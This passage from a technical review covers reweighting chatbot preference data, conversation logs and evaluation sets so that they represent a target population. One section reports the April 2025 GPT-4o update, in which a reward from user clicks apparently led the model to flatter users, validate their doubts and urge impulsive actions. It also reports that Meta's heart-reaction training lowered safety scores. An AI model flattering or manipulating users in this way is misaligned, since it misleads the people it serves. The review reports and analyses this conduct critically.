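The equality holds only for the average over all panels, and the researchers drew just one. That panel may have contained people whose comparisons were unusually useful for training. The confidence intervals come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between panels. Training on ten different panels would show that variation.

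Repeated training on the same data may be a better explanation. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which meant two passes over the full data but about 20 over the panel's. The two models trained on small datasets ranked first and second, and the one with more passes over its data ranked first. The panel model's parameters also moved 0.28% from their starting values, compared with 0.24% for the weighted model.

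The researchers checked for this by training the panel model for only 2,200 steps, which moved its parameters about as far as those of the models trained on all the data. It still came first, and its lead over the unweighted model fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. But 2,200 steps is about 13 passes over the panel data. A more informative comparison would use 145 raters chosen at random, without quotas, and train for the same number of steps. If that model also beat the unweighted one easily, the quotas would explain little of the panel model's lead.

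Dividing by the weights in each batch may also have limited the weighted model's performance. The number of steps implies batches of about 33 comparisons, small enough for this division to noticeably reduce the effect of large weights.

The panel's makeup makes its success harder to interpret. The quotas match American demographics, but the researchers drew from all of PRISM's raters, and only 56 of the 145 panelists were in its US study group, while 27 were in the UK group. Yet the model trained on this mostly foreign panel's ratings followed American principles better than one trained on ratings from 230 Americans. The test may therefore partly measure general answer quality. The Llama models had no chat training beforehand, so a model could rank higher just by learning to answer questions more clearly.

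Using an AI judge adds to this uncertainty. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings agreed fairly well, so the judge was consistent, but Americans might have ranked the answers differently. The group that wrote the principles also left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The experiment is good evidence that changing whose views count changes the model, but weaker evidence that population weights bring the model closer to the public's views.

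A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The panel still performed best on PRISM, but weighting was more competitive when choosing a panel meant discarding much better data. A developer with few underrepresented raters should therefore try weights first, because a panel that meets the quotas may be very small.

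### When large networks stop responding to weights

Weights can also lose their effect as training goes on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one kind of image up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many new images a network labelled as dogs early in training, but made no clear difference after 1,000 passes over the data.

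The reason is that a large network can label every training example correctly, so it has no need to sacrifice some examples for others. Let z be the amount by which the correct label's score leads the wrong one. Once z is large, the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight of w turns this into

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

A weight of 46 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by log 46, or 3.8. That reduction matters when the lead is 2, but training keeps increasing the leads to lower the loss, and a reduction of 3.8 hardly matters when they reach 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

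Copying examples doesn't avoid the problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. In the simplest kind of classifier, long training leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Copying examples doesn't move that boundary, but removing them can. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out some of the cats or dogs had a lasting effect, though weighting didn't.

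Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. If the loss falls like 1/z instead of e^(−z), an example with a weight of 46 needs a lead 46 times as large to reach the same loss as an example with a weight of 1, however long training lasts. In their image experiments, this change raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points over the usual weighted loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) compared the two kinds of loss on six images over ten million passes. The weighted and unweighted models ended up close together with the usual loss but were still moving apart with the slower-falling loss.

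Weights can still be useful if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ended at the same solution with or without weights.

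### What this means for preference training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few passes, which limits how much the weights' effect fades. Byrd and Lipton note that the language model BERT normally gets three or four passes, whereas the most extreme weights took more than 100 to lose their effect. Sana, Wu and Wells trained their weighted model for two passes, so fading probably doesn't explain its small gain. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less, but the weighted Llama model's lead over the unweighted one grew from 0.04 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.08 at 8 billion.

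How the developer collects the comparisons may matter more than the model's size. If every comparison has a different prompt and only one rater, a large enough model can learn each rater's choice separately, so it doesn't have to balance one group against another. If younger and older raters judge the same pair of responses and disagree, the model can't fit both groups' choices because it isn't given the rater's age. The loss is then lowest when the model's predicted probability for a response equals the weighted share of raters who prefer it, and longer training doesn't change that.

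This may help explain why copying worked in the tweet test, where each tweet had several annotations that often conflicted. Byrd and Lipton tried a different kind of conflict by giving 5% of their images the wrong label. The effect of the weights still faded, since each image had only one label, which the network could memorise. A developer who plans to use population weights should therefore show at least some pairs to raters from several groups.

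Another useful check is to train one model with weights and one without, then test both on comparisons from older raters whose data neither model was trained on. If the models perform alike and have fitted nearly all their training data, the effect of the weights may have faded. The developer could stop training earlier or add L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect. But the strength of the penalty then helps determine how much the weights count, so the developer has to tune it as well.

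### Learning weights from a small target dataset

The weights described so far require knowing each rater's attributes. A developer can instead look for weights that make the trained model perform well on a small target dataset from the people the developer wants to represent. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models. They train a model, calculate how slightly increasing each training comparison's weight would change the model's loss on the target dataset, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and repeat. They can also learn to predict a comparison's weight from its text, which lets them weight new data.

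One experiment used 155,577 training comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The target was comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. Training with the learned weights lowered the loss on unseen target comparisons by 15%, to 0.578, while the best method that kept or discarded whole comparisons reached 0.619. There was a lot of room for improvement, because the unweighted model's loss must have been about 0.68, and a model that gave every pair even odds would get 0.69.

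If the target is the general population, the small dataset could be judgments from a reference sample that includes non-users. The method would then give more weight to users' comparisons that help predict non-users' choices, without anyone having to specify which attributes matter. This is an attractive way to handle selection on unobserved traits, but Driss and colleagues tested it only on subject areas and expert prompts, not groups of people. Their target datasets had 3,000 and 6,796 comparisons. Four hundred non-users would each have to judge about ten pairs to supply a similar number, and with fewer judgments the weights could fit a few people's quirks.

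*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that adding learned weights made fine-tuning worse when the weight calculation ignored how the optimiser rescales each step, but improved it when the calculation accounted for this rescaling.

### Using connections between raters

People who give feedback may know one another or belong to the same institutions, so a well-connected community can supply far more than its share of the data. *Graph-Preference Learning* uses information about these connections to adjust how much each person counts. In experiments with simulated networks and with preference data for language models, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard training and reduced differences in performance between language groups. The method suits a developer whose users recruit one another, but it requires knowing how those users are connected, which is sensitive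 information that a demographic questionnaire doesn't collect.

### Answers in proportion to support

Standard training on weighted data still gives only the most popular answer. Kim and colleagues' population-proportional method addresses this problem. It has to estimate what share of people like each answer best, and comparisons between pairs of answers put an upper limit on that share. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can have B as their favourite. For each answer, the method finds the lowest share of people who prefer it to any one alternative, then sets the answer's probability in proportion to that share.

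Suppose 50% of people like A best, 30% like B best and 20% like C best. The supporters of A and B all put C last, while C's supporters are split evenly between A and B as their second choice. A then beats B by 60% to 40%, and both beat C by 80% to 20%. The worst results for A, B and C are 60%, 40% and 20%, so the method gives A 50%, B 33% and C 17%, close to the true shares.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by the option that fared worst relative to its support, with 1 meaning perfectly proportional. Standard training scored 0 and the new method scored 0.49. But people preferred the new method's recommendations to random ones only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model to answer in different styles, proportionality rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50 with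 the new method, while the win rate fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%.

The "population" in this method is the people who supplied the comparisons. If they are all chatbot users, the answers will be proportional to users' opinions. A developer who wants the answers to be proportional to the general population's opinions has to weight the comparisons first.

A developer can also combine groups' views when the model answers, without changing its training. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to generate several perspectives for each demographic group, then averages them to estimate how opinion in a population is distributed. Weighting the groups equally worked better overall than weighting them by population share. Weighting doesn't correct a model's mistakes about what each group thinks. The model's errors were larger for groups with larger weights, so population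 weights gave the most influence to the least accurate estimates.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers who want to protect the worst-served group can adjust the weights during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies a similar principle to chatbots by maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

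The result of group DRO doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. In the example where 70% of younger and 20% of older raters prefer A, the two groups' losses are equal when the model gives A a 50% chance of winning, and any other prediction raises the loss for one of them. The reward model therefore scores A and B the same, whether older people are 2% of the population or 40%. This protects a small minority, but it makes group DRO the wrong method for representing groups in proportion to their share of the population.

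A group can also have a high loss even when the model serves it well. If a group is evenly split between two responses, its lowest possible loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. Group DRO would keep raising the weight of the divided group even if the model predicted its preferences perfectly. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss from its actual loss would avoid this, but the developer would have to estimate the lowest possible loss, which is hard for a small group.

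Group DRO can fail with large networks in the same way that fixed weights do. If the model fits every training comparison, every group's loss is close to zero, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found group DRO needed regularisation to be effective. The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to. Kim and colleagues consider this a serious practical limitation of such methods, because real datasets often don't record group membership.

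## Rebalancing conversation logs and user feedback

Paid raters usually fill in a questionnaire and judge a set number of responses. Chatbot users write as many messages as they like, rarely rate the answers, and mostly tell the developer nothing about themselves. Before weighting logs to a population, a developer has to work out how many people wrote the messages, who they are, and why a few of them left feedback.

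### A few users send most of the messages

*Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) counted students' messages to a course chatbot. Of the 214 students who used it, 18 sent more than half of the messages, while 129 sent fewer than ten each.

This concentration can distort what people seem to want. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with free versions of OpenAI's models. It found requests for fiction in 34% of the conversations, but 2% of the users who asked for fiction made more than 80% of those requests. Counting only one conversation per user reduced the share of fiction to 7.1%.

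Heavy users also ask for different things. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Programming made up 8.9% of conversations among people active on 26 or more days, compared with 5.1% among those active on ten days or fewer. For travel, the figures were 1.2% and 3.2%. Heavy users differed from light users from their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little over time. Heavy users' messages are therefore a poor guide to what light users will ask with more practice.

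WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than they resembled its lighter users. Keeping one conversation per user gives each WildChat user equal influence, but the users themselves are still unusual.

### Counting people instead of messages

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. A hundred heavy users send 45 messages each and 900 light users send five each, so 10% of users send half of the 9,000 messages. To count each person once, the developer divides each group's share of users by its share of messages. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for heavy users' messages and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for light users' messages. By Kish's formula, the weighted data keep

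1 / (0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5) = 1/1.64 = 61%

of their effective size, or about 5,500 messages.

A developer could instead cap the number of messages from each user, or sample users first and then draw messages from each. The last two columns of the table show how many messages, each from a different person, would give the same precision. The final column assumes that messages by the same person are slightly correlated (0.1).

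| Method | Messages used | Heavy users' share of the weight | Worth, if messages are unrelated | Worth, if a person's messages are alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count every message equally | 9,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 2,600 |
| Weights of 0.2 and 1.8 | 9,000 | 10% | 5,500 | 3,800 |
| Cap of ten per user | 5,500 | 18% | 5,500 | 3,700 |
| Cap of five per user | 5,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| One message from every user | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

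Weighting appears to lose much precision only if a heavy user's forty-fifth message is assumed to be as informative as the first. If the correlation between messages from the same user is above about 0.04, giving each person equal weight produces a more precise result than giving each message equal weight.

Weights are the best choice when the developer can easily process every message. A cap of five messages per user is nearly as precise here and cuts processing almost in half. But many real users send only one message, so any cap above one still gives heavier users more influence than their share of the user base.

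Sampling users first is best when someone has to grade each message by hand. Grading five messages from each of 200 users gives only about as much information as grading one message from each of 710 users, even though it takes 1,000 grades. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sampled users first, taking up to 250 Copilot users per country. It excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because it was studying people who used AI repeatedly. A developer aiming to represent the general population should keep those users, because they are probably the most similar to people who don't use AI.

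All of these methods require knowing which messages came from the same person. WildChat doesn't require an account, so Gupta and colleagues started with 12,947 IP addresses and merged those from the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which left an estimated 10,082 users. Counting users this way can treat one person as several if their addresses aren't merged, or many people as one if they share an address, such as a library's.

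Once each user counts equally, the developer can multiply each message's weight by its sender's population weight, such as the age weight computed earlier.

### Heavy users in product experiments

Developers often test an update with an A/B test, in which they give it to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta et al., 2019) points out that frequent users are more likely to visit during the test. Suppose a website has 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes all the daily visitors but only about 50 of the others, so heavy users make up two thirds of the sample instead of half.

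Someone who visits on a share p of days has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^k

of appearing in a test that lasts k days. A week is long enough to catch 99% of the people who visit every other day, but only 21% of those who visit one day in thirty. Because many sites have a lot of very light users, the bias shrinks slowly. Wang and colleagues show that under mild conditions, doubling the length of a test only halves it.

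They propose estimating the bias from the test itself and subtracting it. Let h(k) be the result from all k days, and h(k − 1) the average result when the analyst leaves out one day at a time. Then

corrected result = k · h(k) − (k − 1) · h(k − 1)

In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. In a second simulation, the effect also faded as people got used to the new feature, and the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013.

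The method assumes that the update doesn't change how often people visit, which is doubtful if the update makes a chatbot more entertaining or flattering. The correction also can't represent non-adopters, because their probability of visiting, p, is zero and they never appear in the test, however long it lasts.

The Copilot data suggest that this bias matters for chatbots too. Heavy users completed more of their tasks than light users did, with a gap of 19 percentage points for summaries. A short test could therefore make a model look more successful than it is for the average user. But the completion figures are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked.

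### Correcting for who gives feedback, and on what

Recommender systems had this problem before chatbots did, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Schnabel and colleagues applied inverse propensity weighting to such ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). A propensity is the chance that a rating appears in the data. If N is the number of responses the system gave, y is a rating and π is its propensity, then

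estimated average rating = (1/N) · Σ y/π

where the sum runs over the responses that users rated. This is the same idea as Horvitz and Thompson's estimator from survey sampling.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 coding questions and 1,000 health questions. Users are satisfied with 60% of the coding answers and 90% of the health answers. They rate 5% of the coding answers and 1% of the health answers, whether satisfied or not. The log then contains 50 coding ratings, 30 of them positive, and ten health ratings, nine of them positive. The raw average is 39/60 = 65%. Inverse propensity weighting gives

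(30/0.05 + 9/0.01) / 2,000 = 75%

which is correct.

Inverse propensity weighting works only when the propensities are right, as *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) emphasises. Very small propensities also produce very large weights, which make the estimate noisy. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) describes the common remedy of dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N.

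The harder problem is that satisfaction affects whether people leave feedback. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, only 33% of coding ratings and 75% of health ratings would be positive. Weighting by topic would then give an estimated satisfaction rate of 54%, when the true rate is 75%.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated user feedback on 10,232 AI responses in 18 topics, using GPT-4 scores as the true quality. By those scores, 62% of the responses were good. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to give feedback as satisfied users, the estimate was 26% from the raw feedback and 38% after weighting by topic. When the chance of giving feedback depended only on the topic, the weighted estimate was off by just 0.2 percentage points.

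A model that made assumptions about how often users respond did better, estimating 55% with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It assumed that satisfied users typically respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond. But when satisfaction had no effect on who responded, its estimate was off by 12.5 points.

An operator can't tell from its feedback statistics alone how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate an answer than satisfied ones, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that it can. Seven thumbs-down for every thumbs-up could mean that half the answers are bad and dissatisfied users are seven times as likely to click, or that 87.5% of answers are bad and everyone is equally likely to click. To distinguish these cases, the operator has to ask randomly chosen users to rate an answer, or have people grade a random sample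 of conversations that users didn't rate.

When a user doesn't click, the developer can't tell whether they liked the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, treating every response without one as a negative example. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so many of the negative examples must have been answers that people liked. Hearts were also more common in some kinds of conversation, including emotional chats with the AI and personal writing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects for both the ambiguity of missing feedback and its uneven distribution. On three datasets, it predicted preferences better than methods designed for only one of these problems.

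Some chatbots occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. These choices give the developer comparisons by the people who asked the questions, but some users click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. If careful users choose the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, then a particular user chooses it with probability

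1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The method estimates η from each user's history, and the developer then trains only on choices by attentive users.

This filter could work against population weights. Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose it is 70% overall, but older users like the weaker model's shorter answers and split evenly between the two models. The method would then treat careful older users as random clickers and discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest clustering users when their questions differ, and a developer could similarly estimate a separate μ for each age group. But that wouldn't help with an evenly split group, because its careful members produce the same pattern as random clickers.

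### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The report doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

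The small number of users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the GPT‑4o update, and none of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI wrote in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

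Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence about causation, because the models it compared differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. A small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further with the larger weight, and safety scores fell with both. The model's tone became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts could make it end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

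Population weights probably wouldn't have prevented either problem. If people of every age reward flattery, their clicks will favor it under any weighting. Developers therefore need separate measures of accuracy and safety, no matter how well their feedback represents the population.

### Requests that are missing from the logs

Just as weights can't add non-adopters' judgments, they can't add the questions those people would ask. Suppose 5% of users' requests would be about official letters, compared with 25% of non-adopters' requests. If every American adult counts equally and 49% are users, the right share is

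0.49 × 5% + 0.51 × 25% = 15%

The logs contain only the users' 5%. A developer could triple the weight of those prompts, but only if it knew the 15% figure. Even then, the prompts would describe letters that users had received, in the users' words.

Interviews are the most direct way to find the missing requests. An interviewer can ask non-adopters about the last few times they needed help with a form, a repair or a decision, whom they asked and what they said. Their answers provide realistic wording, but people forget small problems and may not mention things they don't expect a computer to help with.

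A developer could use statistics on work to look for activities that many workers do but that rarely appear in its logs. According to the Harvard Gazette, the 2025 study of ChatGPT matched work-related messages to activities in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Work-related messages were far more common among educated users in highly paid professions. A developer could use national time-use surveys in the same way for activities such as cooking or caring for a relative. Neither source shows whether people want help with an activity, and some activities may be rare in the logs because a chatbot can't help with them.

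Browsing records come closer to actual requests. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares the websites people visit around the time they use ChatGPT with those visited by households of similar age and income that never use it. A developer could use the non-users' records to see which problems they take to other websites, though these records leave out people who are offline.

A developer could collect real prompts from people who don't use chatbots by giving them access to one and logging their conversations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave a random group of students access to ChatGPT, which raised AI use by 66 percentage points, and classified what they used it for from the conversation logs. The developer could log several sessions per person, because people may spend the first one just trying the chatbot out.

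Data from new users are a cheaper but weaker substitute for data from nonusers. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's later users behaved differently from its earlier ones and drove most of the change in what people asked. New users may therefore resemble the next group of adopters more than long-standing light users do. Their data are much less informative about people who don't intend to start using AI.

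The developer still has to decide how much weight to give the collected prompts, because nobody knows how often non-adopters would use a chatbot. Weighting each person equally is a reasonable start, but the developer should check whether its conclusions change if it assumes non-adopters would send half as many requests as users.

### Finding out who the users are

| Method | Who is covered | Main source of error |
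| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking users | People who answer | Refusals and false answers |
| Linking to other records | People who consent or whose records match | Small, unusual samples and wrong matches |
| Inferring from names or writing | Most users | Wrong guesses, often about untypical people |
| Using area averages | Anyone with a known location | Users differ from their neighbours |

Asking a random sample of users is usually best. Some will ignore the question, but the developer knows how active each person it asked is, so it can correct for differences in response rates. If 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users answer, each heavy user's answer gets a weight of 2.5 and each light user's answer gets a weight of 10.

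Linking chat histories to demographics gives richer information about fewer people. The 2026 study *How People Use ChatGPT* obtained complete chat histories from people with known demographics in four countries. But all the participants did paid tasks online, and two thirds were men.

Inference covers more people but still misses some. OpenAI (2026), for example, can infer gender only for some users. Suppose a quarter of all users have names that can't be classified. If women make up 52% of the classified users but only 40% of the rest, they make up 49% of all users.

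Wrong guesses weaken the weights. Suppose 10% of 10,000 users are 65 or over, and a classifier recognises 80% of them but also labels 5% of younger users as older. It labels 1,250 people as older, of whom only 800, or 64%, really are. Among the people it labels as younger, 2.3% are older. If the developer weights the "older" group to 23% of the total, people who really are older get

0.23 × 64% + 0.77 × 2.3% = 16.5%

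of the weight. If 40% of older and 60% of younger people favour response A, the true figure for the population is 55.4%. Unweighted data give 58.0% and these weights give 56.7%, so they remove only half the bias.

A developer can measure the classifier's error rates by asking a random sample of users their age, then adjust the weights. In this example, giving users classified as older 34% of the weight would bring the share of users who are actually older to 23%. This still assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to people's preferences, which is doubtful when it infers age from writing. It would mostly identify older people who write in a typically older way, and they would then represent everyone their age.

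Area averages are the weakest option for age. Suppose 30% of adults in an area are 65 or over. At Pew's usage rates, only about 15% of the area's chatbot users would be that old, so giving everyone there more weight would mostly increase the influence of younger people. Location data can also be imprecise. *WildChat* (2024) could place users only by country and state, and some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation.

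### EU rules on sensitive data

European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender, education and chatbot use are not on the list, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

The EU's AI Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. The article has been in force since late July 2026, while the duties for high-risk systems were postponed.

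Outside the duties of high-risk providers, a developer may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. It must also secure the sensitive data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article doesn't oblige general chatbot developers to look for bias.

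Under these rules, a developer has a reasonable case for checking whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, but probably not for weighting by religion so that the chatbot's tone suits the public. The ban on access by other parties also makes it hard to have an outside company match users to other records. Because the data must be deleted, a developer may have to collect it again when its weights go out of date.

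The extension is contested. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text uses the words "strictly necessary". But *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards. The general rules may also change, because a separate proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

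Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking paid raters about their religion or politics, since raters can explicitly consent to such questions when they sign up. Developers can then use the answers to check whether these attributes affect preferences before trying to learn the attributes of millions of users.

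## Building and weighting evaluation sets

Evaluating a chatbot usually requires a sample of prompts and a sample of people to judge the responses. Either sample can misrepresent the population, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. A test with fixed right answers needs no human judges, but its score still depends on who chose the questions.

Let p(g) be group g's share of the target population, q(t|g) the share of the group's requests that are about topic t, and m(t, g) the share of the group who prefer model X to model Y on that topic. The share of the whole population's preferences that X wins is

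score = Σ p(g) · Σ q(t|g) · m(t, g)

where the first sum runs over groups and the second over topics. Suppose people under 65 are 77% of adults and split their requests evenly between programming and official letters. They prefer X on 70% of the programming requests and 50% of the letters. Older people ask about letters 90% of the time. They prefer X on 60% of programming requests but only 30% of letters.

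| Judges | Prompts | Share preferring X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 only | Typical of people under 65 | 60% |
| All adults | Typical of people under 65 | 57% |
| Under 65 only | Typical of all adults | 58% |
| All adults | Each group's own requests | 54% |

Recruiting representative judges removes only about half of the error, and collecting representative prompts removes less than a third. The rest arises because older people like X least on the topic they ask about most. The simplest fix is to have judges write their own prompts.

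### Who votes on open leaderboards

On an open leaderboard, anyone can write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best known, Arena (also called LMArena and originally Chatbot Arena), ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Chatbot Arena*, the original description of the site by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, refers to "a diverse user base". LMArena tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes make the scores more precise, but Meng's identity implies that they don't make them more representative if the same kinds of people keep voting.

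There is little public information about who votes on Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed its public log of nearly 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log has about 492,000 voter identifiers, which come from network addresses. It records the models, the time, the language and difficulty of the prompt, and the length of each answer, but not the voter's age, gender or education, so an outsider could weight the votes by language but not by those attributes. Heavy users also have a lot of influence, as the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout the period.

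Arena voters also became harder to please. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose by 1.9 points a month among voter identifiers with votes spanning at least a month, so harsher newcomers can't fully explain the increase. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

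This drift could mislead a developer who collects users' ratings in spring and non-users' ratings in autumn, because a change over time would look like a difference between the groups. Collecting both at the same time avoids this problem. Asking people to choose between two answers is also safer than asking for absolute ratings, especially because experience seems to affect how people judge answers. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely than less experienced voters to reject both answers. Non-users might therefore give higher ratings than users only because they have seen fewer good answers.

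*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of Arena, but it is mostly about how the site treated models. It found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others', and had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it.

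LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of these figures. It says that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%, because the lower figure leaves out models such as Llama whose weights are public. Singh and colleagues count those models separately, at 29.7%, so their combined figure of 38.5% is close to LMArena's. The disagreement does not concern who the voters are.

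Singh and colleagues mention only in passing that Arena's users lean towards developers. Their data include votes, prompts and leaderboard scores, but not voters' ages or jobs. They do show that the prompts are unusual and that their makeup changes. One sample of 33,000 included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, far above Russian speakers' share of the world's population. Developers are plausibly overrepresented, but that is not enough information to compute weights.

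Training a model on one group of users' requests can greatly improve its performance on those requests without improving it on other tasks. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which three versions of a small model were fine-tuned, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data coming from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against a Llama model, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

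Voters on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, sometimes also choose which models to compare. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that they did so in 19% of the site's decisive votes. An analyst who wants a representative comparison should separate those votes from the 72% in which the site paired models at random.

### How HUMAINE ranks models for a population

HUMAINE tries to rank chatbots by the preferences of a defined population. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people through Prolific and set up 22 strata, ten in the United States and twelve in Britain. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. These strata overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

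Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five measures: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall preference. An algorithm paired models when the winner was hard to predict, since a predictable result adds little information. At £9 an hour and about 15 minutes a session, the roughly 24,000 comparisons of 28 models would have cost about £54,000 in pay.

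The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and group differences. Each model i has a baseline skill θᵢ. When a particular person compares it with model j, its advantage is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1/√3) · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

where uᵢ = uᵢ(age) + uᵢ(ethnicity) + uᵢ(politics)

Each u is an adjustment for how much more or less that person's group likes the model than other groups do. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of the three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of the three outcomes are then

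P(i wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

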